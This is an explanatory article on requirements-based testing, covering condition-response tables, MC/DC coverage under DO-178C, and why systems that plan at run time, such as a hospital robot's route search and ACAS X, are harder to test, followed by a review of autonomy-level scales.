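# Requirements-based testing of systems that solve problems at run time

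## How requirements become tests

Requirements-based testing checks a system against its requirements, which are written statements of what it must and must not do. Engineers write the requirements and derive test cases from them. For each test, they work out from the requirement what the system should do, then run the test and compare the result with what they expected. Developers of aircraft and spacecraft software rely on the method, and aviation regulators accept its results as part of the evidence for approving a system.

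Requirements-based testing depends on somebody knowing what a correct response looks like before the test runs. Often a designer has already decided this. For example, if a pump must shut off above a certain pressure, the tester raises the pressure and watches the pump. Other systems receive a goal, some constraints and a model of their situation, and compute what to do while they operate, so nobody has written down most of their responses beforehand. Route planners and schedulers work this way, as do AI models that reason through a task, though more loosely.

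### From a requirement to a pass or a fail

*Integrating Tests of Autonomy with SW and People* (Thronesbery, Qaddumi and colleagues, 2017) presents a NASA-funded tool for testing flight software. One example starts with a requirement in ordinary English, that a robotic arm should move more slowly when a person is near it. No tester can check this because "near" and "slowly" have no values, so the next step is to specify them. If the person is 3 feet away or less, the arm must switch to a slow mode that caps its speed at 0.5 feet per second.

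The test case then follows almost mechanically. The test program sends the arm's software a message in which an infrared sensor reports a person at 2.9 feet, then waits for a message announcing slow mode. The arm passes if that message arrives. A second test sends a message in which a camera estimates the same distance, because the rule applies to any sensor.

An arm with its limit wrongly set at 10 feet would pass a single test at 2.9 feet, and so would an arm stuck permanently in slow mode. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide for people who test or approve aviation software, recommends at least three tests for any comparison with a threshold: slightly below it, exactly at it and slightly above it. For the arm, that could mean 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 feet. The third value exposes a gap in the rule, which requires slow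 mode within 3 feet but does not forbid it further out. Testers would need another requirement before they could fail an arm that is always in slow mode.

Testers also record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, a practice called traceability. NASA's *HR-39*, handbook guidance for crewed spacecraft that must keep their crews alive without help from Earth, lists traceability among the measures a project should track. Reviewers can use the record to find requirements that have no tests, and when a test fails, the team can see which requirement the system did not meet.

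All of this is verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Hayhurst and colleagues put it as the question "are we building the system right?" Validation is the separate job of checking that the system does what its users need, which it may fail to do even if it meets its specification.

### Tables of conditions and responses

Thronesbery and colleagues noticed that most of the spacecraft autonomy requirements they worked with had the form "if condition, then response", often with a further response in case the first did not fix the problem. This shared form let them plan to generate tests from templates. It also lets engineers put the rules in a table, with a row for each condition and its required response.

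Names for such a table include condition-response matrix, decision table, state-action table and tabular requirements. Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems, has a feature called the Requirements Table. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, list earlier uses of the format in software for the space shuttle, the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear station and the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. Their worked example is a steam condenser. One row requires the steam temperature to exceed 79.3 once the steam flow has stayed at 4 or above for five seconds. Many temperatures satisfy that row, but any given temperature clearly passes or fails, so a computer can do the checking. The team's program searched for inputs that would make a model violate its table, and found them for 85% of 60 model-table pairs,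 which the team had created by varying both models and tables by hand.

A hospital delivery robot works on a floor of 10 by 10 cells, each either free or blocked, for instance by a parked bed. The robot moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. Its first control program, Controller A, moves it east or west until it reaches the destination's column, and then north or south to the destination. The "next cell" is the one the robot would enter next on this route. Controller A checks the rows of the table below from top to bottom and applies the first one whose condition holds.

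| Row | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot detects a fault in itself | Stop and call a technician |
| 2 | The robot is at its destination | Stop and unlock the drawer |
| 3 | The next cell has been blocked for less than 60 seconds | Stop and wait |
| 4 | The next cell has been blocked for 60 seconds or more | Stay put and call a porter |
| 5 | The next cell is free and the destination is in another column | Move one cell east or west, towards that column |
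| 6 | The next cell is free and the destination is elsewhere in the same column | Move one cell north or south, towards the destination |

Nine tests cover the rows. One simulates a fault and another simulates an arrival. Three check the time limit, at 59, 60 and 61 seconds, and four check the directions of travel. A few more should check the order of the rows. For example, a robot that develops a fault at its destination must call a technician and leave the drawer locked. The expected result for every test is in the right-hand column.

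Row 3 has a counterpart in the American safety standard for driverless industrial vehicles. According to ASTM (2017), the standard requires a vehicle to reduce its kinetic energy if an object appears in its path within the stopping range of its sensors. Testers working with a physical machine will want more than a pass or fail result for such a rule. In ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure* (2025), written for farm robots, testers log the type and position of each obstacle, the distance at which the robot detected it, the reaction time, the final clearance, and any missed or false detections.

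Suppose Controller A passes every test. It will still wait a minute behind a parked bed and then call a porter, even when the cells on either side are free. It meets its specification, but a ward waiting for medicine may find it useless. This is a failure of validation that no test drawn from the table could reveal, because the table requires the controller to wait.

### How aviation checks the tests themselves

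Aviation has worked out this practice in unusual detail. Its main software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance with the US regulator's rules. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists a successor to the circular as planned.

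A safety assessment first assigns the software a level, from A, where failure has the most serious consequences, down to D. Hayhurst and colleagues describe what each level requires under DO-178B, the previous edition, whose levels are consistent with the current ones. Developers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level ones. Tests must cover the high-level requirements at levels A to D and the low-level requirements at levels A to C.

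The team then does a second check, structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code those tests exercised. This check is needed because requirements-based tests can show that intended functions work, but not that the code contains nothing else. Code that no test has reached may point to a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may be code that should not be there. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the purpose of the analysis is either to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate or to provide data for refining them.

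Testers are not allowed to close a gap by reading the code and writing a test to fit it. According to RTCA commentary quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, such tests cannot find a requirement that nobody implemented, and the people who write them tend to accept whatever the code outputs as the expected result.

How thorough the coverage must be depends on the level. Suppose rows 1, 3 and 4 of the robot's table have led to this low-level requirement for its motor software: stop if (obstacle or fault) and moving. Statement coverage, required for levels A to C, means that every statement in the program runs at least once. A single test with an obstacle in front of a moving robot achieves that. Decision coverage, required for levels A and B, means that the whole expression must come out both true and false, so the tester adds a test with a moving robot, a clear path and no fault. Code that ignored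 faults and said only "stop if obstacle" would pass both tests.

For level A the standard is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition, in this vocabulary, is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it. A decision is an expression built from conditions. MC/DC has four parts:

- the tests use every point of entry and exit in the program;
- every decision takes every possible outcome;
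- every condition takes every possible outcome;
- each condition independently affects its decision's outcome, which the tester shows by changing that condition alone and holding the others fixed.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) uses the term "independence pair" for two tests that differ in one condition and produce opposite outcomes. The robot's stop rule has three conditions, so it needs three such pairs, which four tests can provide.

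| Test | Obstacle | Fault | Moving | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | stop |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | stop |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no stop command |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no stop command |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the obstacle, tests 2 and 3 only in the fault, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the robot is moving. The outcome differs within each pair. Three tests would be too few, because each of the three conditions needs its own pair and any three tests contain at most two pairs that differ in a single condition. A program that omits the fault condition fails test 2. One that omits the brackets will probably fail test 4, because many programming languages group "and" before "or", so the program would stop the robot for an obstacle even when the robot is standing still.

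MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For three conditions the saving is small, with four tests instead of eight. A looser variant, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change within a pair if they cannot influence the outcome. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) gives its minimum as 2√n rounded up, which is also four for three conditions. The saving is much larger in an exercise from Hayhurst and colleagues with 36 inputs. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC needs 37. In level A software from five airborne units, most of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, and only two had 36 or more.

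Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss mistakes. If the programmer wrote "obstacle or fault, but not both", the code would pass all four tests and reach full coverage, but a moving robot with a fault and an obstacle ahead would drive on. Only a test with both present would reveal the mistake. The tests MC/DC requires also depend on how the code is structured. A programmer might split the rule into two lines, one that sets "hazard" to "obstacle or fault" and one that stops the robot if there is a hazard and it is moving. Three tests can then satisfy MC/DC on each line separately without showing that a fault stops a moving robot. Hayhurst and colleagues demonstrate this with an expression of the same form.

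### Why the method works for Controller A

The same robot could instead run Controller B, which holds a map of the floor with the blocked cells marked and computes a shortest route around them to the destination. If a bed blocks a cell on the route, the controller computes another route. Its designers wrote a procedure for finding routes and never chose a response to a bed in that cell.

Controller A suits requirements-based testing because few conditions affect what it does next. Its response depends only on its position, its destination, whether it has a fault, and whether the next cell is free, recently blocked, or blocked for a minute or more. With 100 possible positions and 100 destinations, there are at most 100 × 100 × 2 × 3 = 60,000 combinations. A simulator could run all of them, and the table groups them into six cases.

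The designers also chose each of those responses in advance, so the tester can look up the expected result without solving anything. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about remotely operated vehicles, whose specifications define how they should respond to an external stimulus and can therefore be the basis for a formal test plan. To get an expected route for Controller B, a tester first has to find a shortest route, and even tests that covered all of its code would leave most arrangements of beds untried.

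## What it means to work out a response at run time

Controller B is a small example of a run-time solver, a system that works out its responses while operating. Such a system has five parts:

- a goal, which is a state to reach or a quantity to make as large or as small as possible;
- constraints, which rule out some responses even if they would reach the goal;
- a domain model, which represents the current situation, the available actions and the effects of each action;
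- a procedure that uses the model to compare possible responses, by search or by optimisation;
- a response that is the output of this procedure.

The most important part of working out a response at run time is comparing the options. Almost all software computes its output in some sense, even a pocket calculator, but a solver uses the model to predict where several possible responses would lead and picks one that serves the goal.

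Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, divide autonomous behaviour in a similar way. In their scheme, perception and "reflection" build and update a model of the surroundings. Goal management selects the goals that matter at the moment, and planning computes a way to reach them within the constraints. They also include self-adaptation, through which a system adjusts its own goals and methods over time, but a run-time solver doesn't need it and Controller B doesn't have it.

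### A search on a small floor

Suppose the robot's floor had only four columns and three rows, with row 1 at the southern end. The robot is in column 1, row 2, and has to deliver to column 4, row 2. Beds block two of the three cells in column 3. Controller B's goal is to reach the destination in as few moves as possible, and its constraints are to stay on the floor and out of blocked cells. Its domain model consists of the map and the four moves with their effects. For example, moving east adds one to the column number.

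Controller B uses breadth-first search, which explores cells in order of their distance from the robot. It writes a 0 in the robot's own cell, a 1 in every free cell one move away, a 2 in every free, unnumbered cell next to a 1, and so on until it has numbered the destination. It also records which neighbour it reached each cell from.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
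| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | bed | not reached |
| Row 2 | 0 (robot) | 1 | bed | 5 (destination) |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two routes tie for the shortest, at five moves each. One starts south and then east, and the other starts east and then south. If Controller B always checks neighbours in the order north, south, east, west, it finds the southern start first. It then follows its records back from the destination to get the full route, which is south, east three times, and north. Controller A would have driven one cell east, stopped in front of a bed and called a porter a minute later.

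Now a nurse moves the bed in row 3 of column 3 down to row 1. The cells next to the robot have not changed, but Controller B's first move changes from south to north. If another bed then fills the gap in row 3, the search runs out of cells without reaching the destination. The designers have to decide beforehand what the robot should do in that case, and calling a porter is an obvious choice. So even Controller B needs some designed responses, meaning ones chosen in advance for given conditions, including faults and arrivals.

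Planners are solvers that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. According to *Planning Agents*, they have traditionally relied on two simplifying assumptions: the planner starts with all the knowledge it needs, and nothing important happens except through its own actions. Controller B's search relies on both, but neither is a safe assumption in a hospital, so the controller has to search again whenever a bed appears on its route.

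### Two descriptions from military testing

David Scheidt and Christine Piatko wrote the appendix on requirements in the framework by Tate and colleagues. They say that the specification of a remotely operated vehicle defines "what" the response is, while the specification of an autonomous system defines "how" the system should produce the response.

Testers therefore have to check both the code and the algorithm. Scheidt and Piatko point out that testers who prove that a robot's path-planning software correctly implements its specified algorithm must still establish that the algorithm finds a path in all the conditions the robot is meant to handle. For the small floor, a designer could specify a simpler algorithm that always moves the robot to the free neighbouring cell closest to the destination, ignoring beds when measuring the distance and breaking ties in the usual order. With the beds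 in their original places, the robot would move east and then north. The closest free cell would then be the one it had just left, so it would move back and forth between those two cells for ever, even if the code implemented the algorithm correctly.

The distinction applies better to single responses than to whole systems. The same appendix sketches a specification for a driverless lorry, and one requirement is that the lorry stops at red lights. This requirement defines the response as plainly as any row in Controller A's table. The lorry's route, however, comes from a path planner that takes account of traffic and blocked roads.

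The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) distinguishes automation from autonomy, using definitions from a 2013 Air Force strategy. An automated system runs with little or no operator involvement, but it can do only the specific things its designers built it to do, typically with predetermined responses. An autonomous system can respond to situations "that were not pre-programmed or anticipated" before its deployment.

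That wording conflates situations the designers did not anticipate with situations for which they did not choose a response. Controller B's designers anticipated parked beds, so the map can mark a cell as blocked, but they did not choose a move for each arrangement of beds. They may not have anticipated a freshly mopped floor, and if the map has no way to mark a cell as wet, Controller B will plan a route across it. A solver can handle new combinations of the things its model represents, but this does not help it handle things the model leaves out. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, come closer to the definition of a run-time solver. They describe "selection", the capability to identify the available courses of action and choose one, and contrast it with the "state-action lookup tables" of earlier systems.

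### Cases near the border

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21 and leaves it unchanged in between is not a run-time solver. A three-row table can describe its whole behaviour. Its owner has a goal, but the device has no model of the room and does not compare possible actions.

Feedback controllers do more arithmetic. Suppose the robot corrects its motor voltage by 20 times the difference between its intended and measured speeds, in metres per second. If it should be moving at 0.5 and is moving at 0.4, the correction is 2 volts. Nobody wrote that figure down beforehand, but it is still a designed response, because the designers chose a formula that replaces a long list of speed differences and corrections. The controller applies the formula without comparing alternative voltages, and a tester can calculate the expected result by putting in the same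 numbers.

Model predictive control meets the definition. The controller uses a model to predict how a machine or chemical plant would behave over the next few seconds or minutes under different sequences of commands. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the constraints, sends the first command, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. For small problems, engineers can instead solve the optimisation in advance for every state and store the answers. The controller then gives the same responses without solving the optimisation at run time.

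Aviation has a much larger example of solving in advance. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the development of a successor, ACAS X. The developers treated the choice of advice as a Markov decision process, a problem in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and each step has a penalty or reward. A near collision carries a large penalty and an alert carries a small one. Reversing an earlier instruction, or demanding a faster climb or descent, adds a further penalty.

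A computer then solves the problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from the time of a possible collision. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the possible next states. For each state, the action with the lowest total goes into a table. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of states at up to 10 million. The computation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates its state from noisy sensors once a second and uses the table to choose its advice.

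ACAS X, as described, compares actions before take-off, so it is not a run-time solver. But its responses are not designed either, because the developers chose the probabilities and costs and a computer calculated the advice from them. Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In a simplified version of the problem, when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, the best action was sometimes to delay the alert and see which ended up higher, something TCAS does not do.

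The table also lacks whatever the model leaves out. In simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of collision by nearly half compared with TCAS and gave fewer alerts overall, but it gave 38% more alerts for aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways. The developers had not modelled these approaches explicitly, because such approaches carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake.

The older system, TCAS, does more solving in flight. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe its logic as a large collection of rules, and some of those rules carry out a small search. Once TCAS determines that an alert is necessary, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It chooses whichever gives the greater separation from the other aircraft, then compares several vertical rates and selects the lowest that gives enough separation. This part of TCAS counts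 as a run-time solver because it uses a model to compare alternatives against a goal, though it compares very few.

A neural network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands is harder to classify. It runs through a fixed series of calculations, usually with no explicit goal or list of alternatives, so it resembles the feedback controller. Unlike the controller's formula, its numbers come from training, and a tester cannot learn the right command by reading them. Tate and Sparrow say that such networks have "hunches", which training is supposed to make accurate. Such a network is not a run-time solver by this definition unless training has produced something like a search inside it, which would be hard to detect from outside. With or without such a search, nobody wrote down the network's responses in advance. Language-model agents, which receive goals and constraints as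 ordinary text and may write out a plan before acting, fit the definition only loosely.

### Learning, randomness and human control

Discussions of autonomy often treat run-time solving together with other properties. The Department of Defense strategy, for example, explains why there are too many possible decisions to test by describing autonomous systems as characteristically adaptive and intelligent, and possibly able to learn. It concludes that their decisions are either non-deterministic or too complex to examine exhaustively.

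Controller B does not learn, so given the same map, position and destination, it will compute the same route in ten years' time. Harel and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties they describe would remain even if autonomous systems used only models and traditional programming, or if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning. Learning can also happen entirely before a system goes into use. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, says the ACAS X family uses machine learning to optimise its alerts, but the table described in 2012 would still change only when somebody uploaded a new one.

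Solving a problem at run time does not require randomness either. Controller B checks neighbours in a fixed order, which settles every tie. Some planners do pick possible routes at random, so a tester may see different answers to the same problem. But Controller A would also become unpredictable if its designers made it wait for a random time behind a bed, and it would still have no problem to solve. A glossary entry in the Department of Defense strategy, quoted from the National Research Council, treats these properties as separate, stating that a non-deterministic system may or may not be adaptive.

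Scales of autonomy measure how much a system does without people, which is separate from how the system works out its responses. A satellite navigation device solves a routing problem every time somebody enters an address, but a person does all the driving. TCAS gives advice that a pilot has to carry out, whereas a thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it.

### A solver is also a table

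If Controller B always gives the same response to the same input, it is a mathematical function, and any function with a finite number of possible inputs can be written as a table. In principle, somebody could give it every combination of position, destination and blocked cells and record its next move for each. The result would be a condition-response matrix, and a robot that looked up its moves there would behave exactly like Controller B, apart from differences in speed and memory. The same is true if the controller uses random numbers, because they can be listed as one more input.

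*Integrating planning and reactive control* also concludes that the distinction between planned and reactive behaviour is "largely in the eye of the beholder". A system that seems to compute plans can be redescribed as a set of situations and actions, and vice versa. If so, testers may seem to have nothing new to worry about.

This is mathematically right, but AI researchers argued in the late 1980s about whether anyone could build and store such a table. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) had proposed that a planner should prepare a robot for every situation in advance. The robot would carry this "universal plan" and use whichever part fit the situation. In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over. With a universal plan, the robot would not need to plan again after each interruption.

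In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg attacked the idea of universal plans. He defined a universal plan as a function from situations to primitive actions, meaning actions that the robot can carry out immediately. This definition also matters to testers because it rules out a table with "work out what to do" in every row. Such a table would cover every situation, but the solver would still have to work out every response, and a tester could not get an expected result from the table.

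He argues mainly by counting possible plans. If a robot has n sensors that each read yes or no, and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if a plan specifies only whether to act, there are two choices for each situation, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans.

Suppose the robot stores its plan as an electronic circuit made of g gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of gate, and each gate input, as well as the circuit's one output, can be connected to any of the g gates or n sensors. That allows at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits. With 20 sensors, there are about a million situations and therefore more than 2 to the power 1,000,000 plans. But there are fewer than 2 to the power 24,000 circuits with 1,000 gates, so almost none of the plans can fit in a circuit of that size. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates a plan needs will, in general,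 be on the order of 2ⁿ.

He also doubted that real tasks would be easy exceptions. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely. In the baby example, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice could depend on whose baby it is.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions, and that it would equally show vision to be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that can let a system work with far fewer gates. Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which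 can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways. Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates and acts correctly in every arrangement.

Blockhead does this by using very little of the information in the scene. It keeps a few markers on the scene, such as one on the block to copy next and another on a block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of the one it needs, it moves them to the table without reading their letters. The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the size of the whole system because it leaves out the visual system, which moves the markers and reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation's data. Blockhead also stores the positions of its markers, so it is not purely a table from current sensor readings to actions.

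Chapman's reply shows that a system can act well in an enormous number of situations without an enormous circuit. But it does little to help a tester who wants the table. Blockhead is a short procedure that produces the right move in 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and nobody has written those moves out. Controller B's search program might be a few dozen lines long, and nobody has written out its responses either.

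Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans on different grounds. He described them as stored reactions, which take up memory but save time when the robot has to respond. He thought either extreme was undesirable, and argued for using more memory. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later showed that structure can make plans much smaller. For N blocks there are roughly Nᴺ situations, but his universal plans grew only in proportion to N³ because they used variables, so one rule could apply to any block. Going from 10 blocks to 20 multiplies the number of situations by about 10¹⁶ and the size of the plan by about eight.

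The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that a robot could have plans ready for all reasonably likely situations. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he noted that both sides seemed to agree on a distinction between plans that cover every situation and plans that store the results of earlier planning for some of them. The hospital could use the second kind. Controller B might store a route from the pharmacy to each ward that assumes an empty floor, and search only when something was in the way. Testers could then check the stored routes one by one.

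A later paper, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, explains why the choice between memory and time is hard to avoid. A universal plan that covers everything is easy to construct if it may be very large, because it can be a table, or if it may take a very long time to respond, because it can run a planner. Making it both small and fast is difficult for planning problems in general, but can be easier for particular problems. For example, the search for a shortest route on a floor of 100 cells never has to number more than 100 cells.

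### Size, authorship and inspection

For a tester, one practical difference between a run-time solver and a table is size. Controller A's 60,000 combinations fit into six rows because its designers wanted the same response for large groups of them. A full table for Controller B would need entries for about 10³⁰ arrangements of blocked cells. Blockhead and Schoppers's universal plans show that a table this large may still have a short description, but it would describe how to find the answers rather than list them.

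The source of the table also matters. The right-hand column of Controller A's table records what its designers wanted, so a test can reveal that the controller does something else. A table made by running Controller B would record only what Controller B does. If a bug in the search sent the robot the long way round, the table would include that route as the expected result, and every test would pass. Testers who take their expected results from the code have the same problem. The problem is milder with the ACAS X table. Testers can use it to check whether the equipment on an aircraft gives the advice that the developers computed, but not whether that advice is good. To check the advice itself, the developers replayed more than 100,000 encounters between real aircraft and simulated many others.

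They could do so with the final table, before it went into an aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues list among the table's advantages that authorities can standardise and certify it, and manufacturers can install it as it is. At 300 megabytes, the table is too long to read through, but engineers can plot parts of it and look for anything strange, such as the delayed alerts. Controller B computes its entries one at a time, when a robot needs its next move. Before the robot starts work, the hospital can examine the search program and the domain model, and try out a small sample of the routes.

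## What scales of autonomy do and do not tell a tester

Engineers often describe a system by its level of autonomy, a number or name on a scale that runs from full human control to no human control. Buyers and regulators use these levels too, so a tester may hear that a vehicle is at "Level 4" before learning anything about its software. What the tester can conclude depends on what the scale measures. Most scales measure how much people take part, and some also consider the difficulty of the task and surroundings. A few refer to how the system arrives at its responses, which is how Controller A and Controller B differ.

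### Scales of human involvement

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale of autonomy in 1978, for people operating undersea vehicles remotely. Frost, Goebel and Celaya give a later version of the scale's ten levels in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
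| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

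Controller B could run the same search program at most of these levels. It could suggest a route to a porter pushing a trolley (level 4), drive the robot once a nurse approves the route (level 5), or drive the robot immediately and report afterwards (level 7).

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each. A satellite navigation device, for example, has a high level for selecting an action and a low one for carrying it out. According to Frost and colleagues, the main criteria for choosing a level were its effects on the human operator, including mental workload, complacency and loss of skill. Testers could use the four functions as a checklist, but a system could have a high level for selecting actions whether it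 looks them up in a table or uses a planner.

SAE J3016, the standard scale for road vehicles, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3 the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within a particular area, and at level 5 it never needs one.

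SAE's levels do not depend on whether a car learns or follows rules. A shuttle that follows a fixed route around a business park and stops for anything in its way could reach level 4 with very simple rules. People sometimes read the distinction between learning and following rules into the levels anyway. For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) interviewed five practitioners from industry. Some thought that a system had to evolve its own behaviour to be autonomous, while others would include systems that follow rules. The researchers concluded that the practitioners essentially disagreed about levels, like SAE's.

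Recent levels for AI agents also mostly describe the human's part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, the user plans the work and the agent helps when asked. At level 3, the agent makes the plan and consults the user about it. At level 5, the agent produces the whole report alone, and the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch. A high level does not imply a difficult problem. Another of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which has high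 autonomy because it works through large numbers of calculations unsupervised.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level by running it on benchmark tasks without help, then increasing user involvement until it reaches a pass mark. This method mixes up the agent's design and its skill, which they otherwise treat separately. An agent designed to work entirely alone that fails half its tasks would get a lower level because it needs help to pass, and a harder benchmark could lower its level further.

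*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for software development, AL0 to AL4, that describe how people and AI divide authority over the work. It relates each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### Scales that include difficulty

In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described a chart that rates the autonomy of unmanned aircraft from 0 (remotely piloted) to 10 (completely autonomous). An aircraft at level 1 carries out a mission planned in advance, while those at the middle levels can adapt to faults or coordinate with other aircraft. Frost and colleagues report that the laboratory had also tried a simpler scheme, which scored how well a machine could move, obtain energy and protect itself. Researchers could use it to place an ant, a toaster and a human on one chart, but found it inadequate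 for unmanned aircraft.

Clough also distinguished an automatic system, such as an autopilot that executes its plans exactly as programmed, from an autonomous one that can choose its own actions. This is close to the difference between the two controllers, but the chart combines it with other factors, so an aircraft may move up the chart because it has a planner or because it can cooperate with more aircraft.

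A working group sponsored by NIST, the US standards institute, separated some of these factors in the ALFUS framework. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes its three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. "Level of autonomy" refers only to human independence. The group added the other two axes because a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle but is not highly autonomous. Similarly, an ant and an unmanned vehicle might have the same level of autonomy in totally different contexts.

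One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices a robot has by the number of correct ones. In the middle of a huge flat field, every move is correct and the ratio is 1. The result depends heavily on what counts as correct. If a correct move is one that begins a shortest route, two of the robot's four possible first moves are correct on the small hospital floor with two beds in column 3, so the ratio is 2. Without the beds, only the move east is correct, so the ratio is 4 and the empty floor counts as more complex.

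The group also considered adding the three scores together, but generally agreed that a single number was too simple. Huang and colleagues give examples that all total 15. One system scores 2 for mission complexity, 5 for environmental complexity and 8 for human independence, while another scores 7, 2 and 6. Testers would probably want to try the first in many different surroundings and the second on many different missions.

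One ALFUS measure is the percentage of a mission that a vehicle can perform without a plan made in advance. A tester cannot tell from this measure whether a vehicle solves problems at run time. Controller B would score 100% for its routes, and so would Controller A, which follows its rules from cell to cell and never has a plan.

Such scales can be hard to apply even for their intended purpose. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describe an earlier trial of ten frameworks, including ALFUS and the Air Force chart, on six unmanned aircraft. Four of the frameworks could classify all six aircraft, but only one could do so unambiguously. Even that one failed to distinguish between an aircraft that could work unsupervised, one that needed supervision and one that a person flew remotely.

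Gyagenda and Roth also object that levels such as SAE's do not show how well a vehicle performs. They add a "degree of autonomy", which depends partly on how reliable each capability is. To measure reliability, they divide the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the requirement allows in the system's errors by the variance that testers observe. If the hospital allows a standard deviation of 4 centimetres in the robot's stopping position and the robot achieves 2, its score is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If the robot's standard deviation exceeds 4 centimetres, its score is 0. This score is more useful to a tester than a level because it starts from a requirement, but it only works where the tester can measure an error. To measure the error in Controller B's routes, the tester would have to know the best routes.

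### Scales that separate stored responses from computed ones

The European space standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11 comes closest to the tester's distinction. It defines four levels of autonomy for a spacecraft carrying out its mission. At E1, controllers on the ground run the mission and the spacecraft handles only some safety problems by itself. At E2, it carries out a schedule of commands the controllers sent. At E3, it can respond to events by running procedures stored on board. At E4, it receives goals and works out on board how to achieve them.

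The step from E3 to E4 resembles the step from Controller A to Controller B. For a spacecraft at E3, testers can simulate each event and check that the right procedure runs. At E4, those tests would cover only the remaining designed responses. The lower levels, however, mainly reflect how much the ground controllers do. At E2, the controllers may use a planner on the ground to write the spacecraft's schedule. That planner needs testing too, but people can inspect each schedule before sending it.

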